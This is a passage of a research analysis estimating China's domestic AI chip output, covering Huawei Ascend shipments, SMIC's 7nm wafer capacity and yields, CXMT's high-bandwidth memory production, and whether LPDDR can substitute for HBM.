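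Huawei's output has been growing, but even the larger figure for the part China could repeat alone would be lower than the total Huawei reached with foreign help in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 chips for that year, or about 575,000 H100e if a 910B has half the power of a 910C.

These numbers are less certain than they appear in the table. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's planned shipments, and Epoch AI infers that CXMT could have supplied their memory. The 240,000 950DTs need nearly a million working stacks of Chinese HBM, not counting any lost in failed packages, but Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Huawei does not say who makes the memory it sells under its own name.

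### Shipments in late 2026

News from the second half of 2026 suggests that Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT is too high. According to Huawei's (2026) summary of a press session on 17 September, Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the company, said that 950DT systems were still being tested and that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He also said the supply of 950PRs on the market was "not very big", which is surprising because Huawei had planned to ship hundreds of thousands of them.

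Some 950DTs were already in use by then. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei would start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) described a cluster in Shanghai that launched in September and holds up to 1,024 of the chips, and one in Shantou that began operating in November. The Shantou project cost about $150 million, which would have bought 7,500 chips if all of it had been spent on them at $20,000 each, a price Epoch AI considers reasonable.

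DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei also says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, but doesn't say how many are in place. These plans are better evidence of demand than of supply. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent because of a component shortage. Xu expects the global shortage of AI chips to last until 2029, and China's possibly longer, according to 世界新聞網's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*.

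IDC's figures also suggest a lower total. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, assuming it exported only a few. If no 950DTs arrived until 2027, Epoch AI's other figures would give 1.18 million chips for 2026, close to double IDC's count for the first half. Those chips would equal about 720,000 H100e, of which 379,000 would come from chips with Chinese memory, all of them 950PRs. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since Huawei has delivered some 950DTs, and a delay of a few months is weak evidence about what it could make in 2028. But for 2026, a total somewhat below Epoch AI's median looks more likely than one above it.

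### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei makes fewer than half of China's own AI chips by number. According to 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*, IDC counted about 2 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, about 64 percent of them from Chinese companies. Huawei had 28 percent of the whole market, Alibaba's chip design arm T-Head had 7 percent (about 140,000 chips), and Cambricon had 5 percent (about 100,000). Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin had 4 percent, Hygon had 3 percent, and smaller Chinese firms shared about 17 percent.

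The computing power this adds is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes Huawei has about 80 percent of Chinese AI computing power, which would put national output in 2026 at 1.1 million H100e. If the other firms' chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, IDC's unit shares would imply nearly 2 million. The lower figure may well be closer, since IDC counts a small chip the same as a 910C. Even so, an estimate of China's reserve that includes only Huawei probably misses at least a fifth of current output.

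The other designers have also used foreign parts. If Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million HBM stacks, about 2.6 million went to other firms. The other designers will increasingly need the same Chinese inputs as Huawei. Cambricon gets dies from SMIC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's rivals to take a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. The bank UBS expects shortages of HBM and advanced fab capacity to limit Chinese shipments in 2026 and 2027. After a cap collapsed, Beijing could direct wafers and memory to whichever firm got the most computing power out of them, but the firms would still share one supply.

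## How many logic dies Chinese fabs can make

SMIC makes nearly all of China's 7nm-class wafers. Its output of AI dies depends on how many of these wafers it can make, how many it can spare from phone chips, and how many dies on each wafer work. SMIC doesn't publish these figures, and outside estimates conflict.

### Printing fine lines in several passes

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how close together it can print lines. The best DUV machines project 193-nanometre (nm) light through water to sharpen the image, and can print lines roughly 80 nm apart, measured centre to centre, in one exposure. SMIC needs much finer lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip for SemiAnalysis, found metal wires 32.5 nm apart. Two interleaved exposures would only get down to about 40 nm, so SMIC has to divide the pattern at least three ways.

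The most direct method is to print every third line, etch it, coat the wafer again, and print the next set of lines in the gaps. Each set must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. A second method needs fewer exposures. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches away everything except the film on the ridges' side walls. Two thinner ridges replace each original, and a second round turns those two into four. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps. Chipmakers usually combine the two methods.

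Both methods take up machine time. A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine for about three times as long, so the same machines process fewer wafers. The second method shifts much of the work to deposition and etching tools. CSIS found that in late 2024 SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14nm and finer processes, but was making only about 20,000 a month at 7nm and was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. The second method's reliance on deposition and etching probably helps explain this gap.

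Extra steps also create defects. If each of 30 additional steps left 99 percent of the dies unharmed, only 74 percent would survive them all. The fab pays for every step, including those on dies it later throws away. A shortage of inspection tools makes it harder to find which step caused the defects.

### N+2 and N+3

According to CSIS, SMIC has been making 7nm chips since July 2021. It made most of them on its N+2 process until N+3 arrived in the Kirin 9030. TechInsights, which identified N+3 by examining that chip (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025), calls it a scaled evolution of the 7nm process. Tom's Hardware places it between 7nm and 5nm, less than a full generation ahead of N+2.

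SMIC's new process matches the transistor density of N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process. Its finest wires are about 10 percent closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop chip, though Ahmad and Wagner call this a cherry-picked measure. They found that achieving this density made SMIC's process more complex, less efficient and harder to control.

A process that can make small phone chips profitably may still do badly on larger AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on such large dies. That seems too strong. SMIC already makes the Ascend 950PR on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. TechInsights may well be right that yields are low, but SMIC can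 tolerate that because it has state backing.

### Estimates of the wafer count

| Source | Date | Coverage | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Early 2025 | SMIC, 7nm | 20,000, with a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | February 2026 | China, 7nm and possibly 5nm level | Fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
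| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | February 2026 | China, about 22nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |

Patel and colleagues call their figures conservative, but two months after the date of their first figure, Nikkei's sources gave one less than half as large.

The estimates probably conflict partly because they define capacity differently. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, telling investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the early purchases might not form production lines in 2026. An analyst who counts lithography machines or floor space will get a higher figure than one who counts finished wafers. According to CSIS, SMIC had planned to divide its 85,000 wafers evenly between two plants, or about 42,500 for the 7nm plant. That is close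 to Patel and colleagues' figure for the end of 2025, so their figure may reflect the plant's full capacity more than what SMIC was running at the time.

Timing could explain some of the rest. Patel and colleagues forecast capacity, while Nikkei's sources described output, and SMIC's wafers spend months in the fab. If wafer starts rose steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 a month during 2025, the wafers finished in February 2026 would have been started around the middle of 2025, when starts were about 32,000 a month. This would close roughly half the gap.

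UBS's estimate supports the lower end. If SMIC had capacity for 45,000 7nm wafers a month, that would account for almost all of UBS's total, which also includes SMIC's 14nm line. Tom's Hardware expected the wider total to reach 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, but didn't say how much of the increase would be 7nm-class.

Later news suggests scarcity but gives no better count. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter and was raising its prices. The utilisation figure is weak evidence about AI dies because it covers the whole company, including its older processes. Revenue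 rose again in the third quarter, which Zhao attributed to AI-related demand for power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), but few of those chips need a 7nm process.

About 20,000 wafers a month seems a safer estimate than 45,000 for the capacity of working lines in early 2026. SMIC could reach the higher figure fairly quickly if it obtained the missing tools, since it already has much of the rest of what it needs.

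### Yield and die size

Suppose fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then catches A × D of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

yield = exp(−A × D).

A die works only if both its halves do, so doubling a die's size squares its yield. If 70 percent of small dies work, only 49 percent of dies twice their size will.

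Epoch AI illustrates the effect with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 mm². If 70 percent of these chips work, D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives a yield of 18 percent for the Ascend 910C's dies of about 665 mm², and 35 percent for the Ascend 950's dies of about 400 mm².

The figure for the 910C is close to what people in the industry told CSIS in early 2025. They said that about 20 percent of SMIC's 665 mm² AI dies were fully functional, while its phone chips yielded between 50 and 70 percent. They disputed a Financial Times report that the AI dies yielded 40 percent. The formula supports their account, at least for that date, because a 40 percent yield on the large dies would imply about 83 percent on a 137 mm² phone chip, well above the range they gave. TSMC got only about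 41.5 percent on Nvidia's GPUs when it started making them at 7nm in 2020.

CSIS suggests that the Financial Times' sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Nvidia can sell such dies by switching off the damaged parts, but Huawei's customers have shown little interest in them. A government that needed chips quickly might accept them. If CSIS's explanation is right, accepting those dies would have doubled the usable output of each wafer, though the extra chips would have been slower.

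The formula is only a rough guide. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies are free of defects than the formula gives, but some defect-free dies run too slowly or use too much power. Epoch AI's 70 percent is also an assumption, and it describes a phone chip older than N+3. SMIC's defect density may well be higher on the newer process, at least at first.

### The wafers needed for 1.5 million chips

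A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to that of 177 dies of 400 mm². Rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle, so some of that area is lost at the edge. The usual approximation for this loss, π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area), gives 33 dies, which leaves about 143. With a yield of 35 percent, about 51 of them work. The same method gives 80 dies of the 910C's size, which matches CSIS's count, and about 14 of those work.

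Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026. If all of them were 950s, which use two dies each, they would need 3 million good dies. At 51 good dies per wafer, that is about 59,000 wafers a year, or roughly 5,000 a month. This is an illustration, because Epoch AI's total includes 430,000 910Cs and nobody outside the companies knows the true yield. The table shows how the number of wafers changes if the phone chip yields less than 70 percent.

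| Yield of a 137 mm² phone chip | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Wafers a month for 1.5 million 950s | Wafers a month for 1.5 million 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 51 | 4,900 | 17,600 |
| 60% | 23% | 32 | 7,700 | 37,100 |
| 50% | 13% | 19 | 13,200 | 90,000 |
| 40% | 7% | 10 | 25,300 | 266,000 |

The table leaves out packaging failures. If one package in five failed, every wafer figure would rise by a quarter. The table also leaves out the smaller dies that seem to handle the 950's input and output. Those dies need wafers too, though perhaps on an older process.

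On the most favourable row, making 1.5 million 950s would take a quarter of Nikkei's figure for the whole country. If the phone chip's yield were only 40 percent, it would take more than the entire figure. Yield matters as much as the wafer count, and SMIC can improve it without buying another lithography machine. CSIS notes that engineers learn from the wafers they process, so higher output tends to raise the yield.

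The table also suggests that Huawei accepted a lower rating for the 950 to get more computing power from China's scarce wafers. Each 950 has only about two-thirds of a 910C's rated computing power, but a wafer yields about three and a half times as many 950s. On the 70 percent row, a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much rated computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

### Phones and other customers

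AI chips compete with phone chips for the same wafers, and now for the same process, since SMIC uses N+3 for both the Kirin 9030 and the 950PR. The method above gives about 459 phone chips of 137 mm² per wafer, of which 321 would work at a 70 percent yield. The same wafer would give about 25 complete pairs of 950 dies. Each 950 therefore displaces about 13 working phone chips, while a 910C made at SMIC would displace about 45.

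Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it made 10 million fewer, the freed wafers would supply dies for almost 800,000 Ascend 950 chips, rated at about 400,000 H100e in total before packaging losses. That is nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total AI chip output in 2026. The government could order this change, and people could keep their old phones for another year.

Huawei may move some wafers from phone chips to AI chips without an order. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that phone chips made better business sense for SMIC, which was more plausible when Ascend dies were large. If a 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies would bring in about $500,000 of chips, and phones from the same wafer would have to sell for nearly $1,600 each to match it. At the same price per chip, a wafer of 910C dies would bring in less than phones selling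 for $450 each. These estimates ignore the cost of memory and of everything else in a phone, but they suggest that the smaller die has made AI chips much more attractive. If Huawei has already moved its wafers to AI chips when a cap collapses, fewer will be left to redirect.

Besides phones, Huawei needs 7nm capacity for laptops, data-centre processors and telecoms equipment, according to CSIS. SMIC also has other customers, but Huawei is the most important and has enough leverage over SMIC to restrict the wafers its Chinese rivals receive.

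Adding up these uses gives another check on the capacity estimates. If Huawei needs 40 million phone chips a year, they take about 10,400 wafers a month at the 70 percent yield. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's forecast take another 3,500, and rival AI chips and Huawei's other products could plausibly bring the total close to 20,000. If SMIC really had 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, it would be hard to explain why 15 designers were competing for them. Poorer yields don't fully explain the gap, because a 50 percent yield on phone chips would only raise the total to about 24,000. Either SMIC has far less working capacity than Patel and colleagues forecast, or its yields on N+3 are worse than any of the sources suggest, and both would mean a smaller reserve.

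The shortage of 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM, also suggests that logic dies may be limiting Huawei's output. Huawei acknowledged in September that its production capacity fell short of domestic demand, Tom's Hardware reported. A shortage of ordinary memory could be responsible instead. But the more Huawei relies on chips without HBM, the more likely logic dies are to limit its output.

Even so, SMIC could supply many more AI dies than it does now. Every 10,000 wafers a month used for 950s would add between about 460,000 and 1.2 million H100e a year, depending on whether phone chips yield 50 or 70 percent, and assuming one package in five fails. Half of Nikkei's 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for that. Half of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would give between 1.4 million and 3.7 million H100e a year. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei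 could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its available logic dies. At CSIS's 20 percent yield, that would take about 52,000 wafers a month. They expected Ascend dies to need 20,000 at most, so they were probably assuming a much higher yield. These totals reflect only the supply of logic dies, and each chip would still need memory.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

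JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. Multiple patterning must account for some of the difference, because each extra pass adds a round of coating, exposure, etching and inspection, and wafers often queue before each step. The queues are longer in a busy fab with too few inspection tools.

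A wafer started on the day a cap collapsed would therefore produce no usable chips for most of a year. Redirecting phone capacity wouldn't avoid the delay, because SMIC can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into an AI wafer. It would have to finish or scrap the phone wafers already in the plant and start AI wafers from scratch. SMIC could speed up the first batches by moving them to the front of every queue, but this would delay everything behind them.

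Because production takes so long, a country that has kept its lines running also has a stock of unfinished wafers. If SMIC starts 5,000 Ascend wafers a month and each takes eight months, about 40,000 are in production at any time. On the favourable yield, they contain enough good dies for about a million 950s. An agreement that counted only finished chips would leave these wafers out.

Memory may take less time to make than logic. Epoch AI estimates five months from the start of an HBM wafer to the finished AI chip that uses it. If this and the estimate for logic are right, Huawei would have to start its logic dies three months before the matching memory or use stored dies, as it has done with those TSMC made for it.

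### Stacked logic dies

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, its technique for stacking logic dies. The fab makes two thin layers of logic and joins them face to face with dense copper connections, a process called hybrid bonding. Signals can then pass between layers instead of travelling across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei already uses the technique in its Kirin 9050 phone chip, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Epoch AI reports that Huawei claims 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed for this year's stacked phone chip.

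AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and the lower layer's heat has to escape through the upper layer or the package. Defects also compound. If 70 percent of 137 mm² dies worked and Huawei bonded them without testing them first, about half of the two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, only about one in eight stacks of 400 mm² dies would. Testing the dies and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but would require placing each die individually with great precision.

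On the roadmap Epoch AI describes, the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding stacking is the 990, due in 2030. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reported in September that the Ascend 970, due in 2028, and the 980, due in 2029, would both use a new "Tao architecture". That probably refers to Huawei's Tau Scaling, a broader programme that also covers faster links between chips and better software, so the report isn't good evidence that stacking will come to the Ascend before 2030.

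Stacking would do little for a country short of wafers. The density figures are calculated by dividing the transistors in both layers by the footprint of one, but SMIC still has to print each layer on a wafer. A fully stacked chip with twice the logic therefore uses about twice the silicon, plus whatever is lost to failed bonding. LogicFolding would give Huawei better chips, and perhaps somewhat faster ones for the same number of transistors, but SMIC would have to supply the extra wafers. Huawei's stacked phone chips may already be using some of them.

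## High-bandwidth memory and packaging

CXMT processes many times more wafers each month than SMIC does at 7nm, but few of them become high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of the HBM it tries to make doesn't work. An Ascend 950DT needs four working HBM stacks. Until CXMT gets better at making them, extra logic dies from SMIC can only go into storage or into chips with slower memory.

### How a memory maker builds a stack

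HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as ordinary DRAM, but connects its dies in a vertical stack. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry data and power up and down the stack. The maker then glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds the wafer to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper, and cuts it into dies. It stacks eight or twelve of these on a base die and joins them with tiny bumps of solder.

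Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory as from a wafer of HBM. HBM dies are three or four times larger than ordinary memory dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects.

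In one model, 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies pass their tests on the wafer. If CXMT stacked dies without testing them, the chance that all eight in a stack worked would be 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400. Memory makers therefore test the dies and stack only the good ones, but stacking also causes losses. Thin dies crack or warp, heat strains the joints, and one bad layer can ruin the other seven.

Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's yield at this stage at 70 percent for eight-layer stacks. If every layer carries the same risk, each one succeeds 95.6 percent of the time, so 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks and 49 percent of sixteen-layer stacks would work. The real figures would probably be lower, since taller stacks are harder to bond and cool. Tom's Hardware reported that even SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, told investors in late 2026 that making stacks shorter was a way to produce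 more of them with the same capacity.

Huawei is working on another method, a custom HBM design that it will present in February 2027 at ISSCC, a chip-design conference, according to 王 (2026), *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. The design joins five whole wafers by hybrid bonding, as in Huawei's stacked phone chips, and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. But a maker that bonds whole wafers can't discard bad dies before bonding. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59 percent of the stacks would, even with perfect bonding. At CXMT's yield of 35 percent, about one stack in 190 would work, though spare memory cells might rescue some. Huawei has not disclosed who would make the memory or at what yield (unwire.hk, *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300*, 2026).

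### From wafers to finished chips

The number of AI chips that a supply of HBM wafers can support is

chips = W × d × f ÷ n × b ÷ s × p

where W is the number of wafers, d the dies on each wafer, f the share of dies that pass their tests, n the dies in a stack, b the share of stacks that work, s the stacks in a chip and p the share of finished packages that work.

Suppose CXMT starts 10,000 wafers for the 96 GB version of the 950DT. CXMT doesn't publish the number of dies per wafer (d), so 500 is an assumption, which fits a die of about 125 mm². The memory yields, 35 percent for dies and 70 percent for stacks, come from Wang and colleagues, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. The wafers hold 5 million dies, of which 1.75 million pass. These make about 219,000 stacks of eight, of which 153,000 work. At four stacks per chip, that is enough for 38,000 chips, of which nearly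 31,000 work after packaging. Each is equivalent to about half an H100e, so 10,000 wafers add about 15,500 H100e.

CXMT's overall yield in this example is just under 25 percent. SK Hynix's is about 70 percent, according to unnamed Reuters sources cited in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If CXMT matched that yield, the same wafers would support nearly three times as many chips.

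In this example, a logic wafer at SMIC's most favourable yield holds about 25 working pairs of Ascend 950 dies. CXMT would have to process nearly seven memory wafers to make enough HBM for them, but only between two and three at SK Hynix's yield. As CXMT's yield improves, the shortage could therefore move from memory to logic without a new memory fab.

### CXMT's progress up to December 2026

By October 2025, CXMT had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei, according to Han and Li's article in the trade paper DIGITIMES, *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. DIGITIMES said CXMT planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing the next generation, HBM3E, in 2027. It also expected CXMT to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2025.

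CXMT's mass production of HBM3 then slipped from the first half of 2026 to the second. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relayed a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT was still testing the memory and had placed no orders for mass production. One industry source doubted that mass production would start in 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 steadily, and might skip HBM3 for HBM3E because customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

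CXMT appears to have started making HBM3E sooner than planned, but only in small quantities. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported the production at the end of August. According to The Investor's account of that report, T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. None of the three companies confirmed this.

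In late October, Reuters' sources said that limited production would begin within two months, with yields of only 20 to 30 percent. One said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests. The yields are close to the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues had modelled for HBM3 in June, but CXMT may still have made progress between June and October, because HBM3E is harder to make than HBM3.

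By late November CXMT had reportedly moved HBM3E into risk production, an early run before it has finished qualifying the process. The Shanghai packaging plant was due by the end of 2026, apparently a year late. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as 30,000 "units" a month. The plant could supply only about 72,000 working 950DTs a year if a unit is a finished stack, or about fifteen times as many if it is a wafer. Wafers seem more likely, since the plant will cost at least $2.5 billion and SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026.

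Huawei doesn't seem to be counting on CXMT in the near term. It has reportedly told some customers that much of the HBM in its 960DT, due in early 2027, will still come from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to unwire.hk.

### Epoch AI's projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets a falling share of that HBM, and that XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei.

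With Epoch AI's five-month lag from HBM wafer to AI chip, AI chips made in 2026 use memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when its production was well below its year-end rate. The lag and the gradual increase in production together reduce the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what the year-end rate would suggest.

The table's first three columns are inputs. The rest is a rough reconstruction that assumes wafer starts rise steadily through each year and applies the yields from the worked example to all three years.

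| Year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month at year-end | Huawei's share | Wafers behind Huawei's chips, with XMC's | 950DTs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% | 90,000 | 280,000 | 140,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% | 308,000 | 940,000 | 480,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% | 544,000 | 1,670,000 | 840,000 |

These results are close to Epoch AI's estimates of 240,000 chips in 2026 and about 1 million H100e in 2028. For 2028, Epoch AI assumes better yields but also a newer chip that carries more memory per unit of computing power, which partly offsets the gain. If Huawei kept making the 96 GB 950DT and CXMT reached SK Hynix's yields, the wafers for 2028 would support about 2.4 million H100e, more than double Epoch AI's estimate.

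The near-term wafer forecast may be too high. CXMT expects to begin "limited production" around the end of the year, so it is probably not about to process 30,000 wafers a month. It may already make custom memory for Huawei that the reports about HBM3E don't cover, which would explain where the 950DTs now in service get their memory. But if CXMT's whole expansion ran a year late, Huawei's output in 2028 would be more than 40 percent lower.

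Epoch AI made a much rougher calculation for 2030, using optimistic assumptions. It assumed that Chinese firms would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. This gave 12 to 18 million H100e for Huawei in 2030. TweakTown reported that Citrini Research, an investment research firm, forecasts only 1.41 million DRAM wafers a month for the whole country. If everything else stayed the same, that would reduce Huawei's total to between 8 and 13 million H100e.

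The chip in this scenario, the Ascend 980, is also hypothetical. Huawei hasn't published its specifications, so Epoch AI assumes that performance keeps doubling with each generation while memory grows more slowly. This gives the 980 three times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as the 960DT, which accounts for a good part of the jump between 2028 and 2030.

To provide that much computing power, SMIC would have to supply roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips alone, even if it kept the favourable yield, made its next process 20 percent denser as planned, and lost only one package in five. That is about as many as the 100,000 wafers a month that Beijing reportedly wants for all advanced chips within a year or two. Better yields would reduce the requirement, but the 2030 estimate is better treated as an upper limit set by memory supply than as a forecast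 of chip production. Epoch AI says its figures through 2028 would also be upper bounds if logic or packaging were scarcer than memory.

### The report of 60,000 wafers a month

In February 2026, the South Korean outlet MK reported that CXMT planned to allocate 20 percent of its production, about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3, according to Wccftech's *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk*. That is twice the rate SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2026. At the yields in the worked example, 60,000 wafers a month would support about 1.1 million H100e a year, so China would already have enough memory for the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028.

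CXMT doesn't appear to have carried out this plan. It hadn't ordered what it needed for mass production, and its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Nearly all its revenue still comes from ordinary memory, which a worldwide shortage has made very profitable. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. CXMT gives up some of that profit whenever it moves a wafer to HBM, and most of the HBM it makes fails.

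If a cap collapsed, Beijing could order CXMT to make more HBM despite the commercial argument against it. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have a total capacity of 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. Switching 100,000 wafers a month to HBM would, at today's yields, provide enough memory for about 15,000 logic wafers a month, three-quarters of what all of SMIC's 7nm lines probably made in early 2026. But the forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month for 2028 already assumes some government pressure, so an order from Beijing would not add another 100,000. To convert its lines, CXMT would also need enough via-making equipment, some of which is under export controls, and enough capacity to stack the dies.

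### The smaller memory makers

Since early 2024, XMC has been building an HBM line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month. That is a tenth of CXMT's expected rate at the end of 2026, which matches Epoch AI's assumption. However, Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that XMC had produced any HBM. Without XMC's HBM, the estimates for Huawei would fall by about an eighth. XMC would also need a line more than three times as large to keep to a tenth of CXMT's output in 2028.

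YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, is testing DRAM on about 5,000 wafers a month and has set aside roughly half of a new fab in Wuhan for DRAM. That fab should reach 50,000 wafers a month by 2027, but its planned DRAM is LPDDR and still has to pass qualification. JHICC processes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and about 90 percent of its output goes to Huawei, but it makes an older kind of memory on a 25nm process. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company with reported backing from Huawei, is still building a 28nm line. The analyst Jim Handy doubts that line could make HBM.

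These firms might do better with CXMT's help. The government is pressing CXMT to share its technology with JHICC, SwaySure and XMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. But CXMT hasn't mastered HBM itself, so for the next few years it can help them more with ordinary memory than with HBM.

### Whether LPDDR can replace HBM

Because HBM is hard to make, Huawei could use LPDDR instead, as it seems to have done with the Ascend 950PR. CXMT has plenty of LPDDR. If a wafer yields about 1,100 GB of it, three times the amount of HBM per wafer in the worked example, the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned for 2026 would need about 7,000 wafers a month, or 2 percent of CXMT's capacity.

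LPDDR's weakness is its narrow connection to the processor. A typical LPDDR package has 64 data lines, while an HBM3 stack has 1,024 and sits right beside the logic die. CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X moves about 10.7 gigabits a second on each line, or 85 gigabytes a second per package. A chip would need 19 such packages to reach the 950PR's 1.6 terabytes a second, and 47 to match the 950DT's 4 terabytes a second. The edges of the logic dies have limited room for wiring, and packages farther away need longer wires that use more power.

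How much this matters depends on the workload. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and fits on a single chip. Processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 140 billion operations. Either version of the 950 can do that in 0.14 milliseconds at its rated speed.

During prefill, the stage when the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together. The arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt takes at least 560 milliseconds. In that time the chip needs to read the parameters about once, which takes the 950PR 44 milliseconds, so faster memory would hardly speed up prefill.

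During decode, the stage that writes the answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all 70 GB again for every token. This limits the 950PR to about 23 tokens a second and the 950DT to about 57. On both chips, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each user. The 950PR would need about 310 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 950DT about 125. But the chip must also read each user's stored conversation context separately. Memory bandwidth therefore limits long conversations, and AI agents that keep a lot of text in context, even with many users.

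This is why Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill. 王 reports that Huawei also intends the chip's memory for recommendation systems and stresses its low cost. Export controls don't limit which chips American AI companies can buy, but Epoch AI suspects that they may also use different chips for the two stages. It points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has specifications much like the 950PR's.

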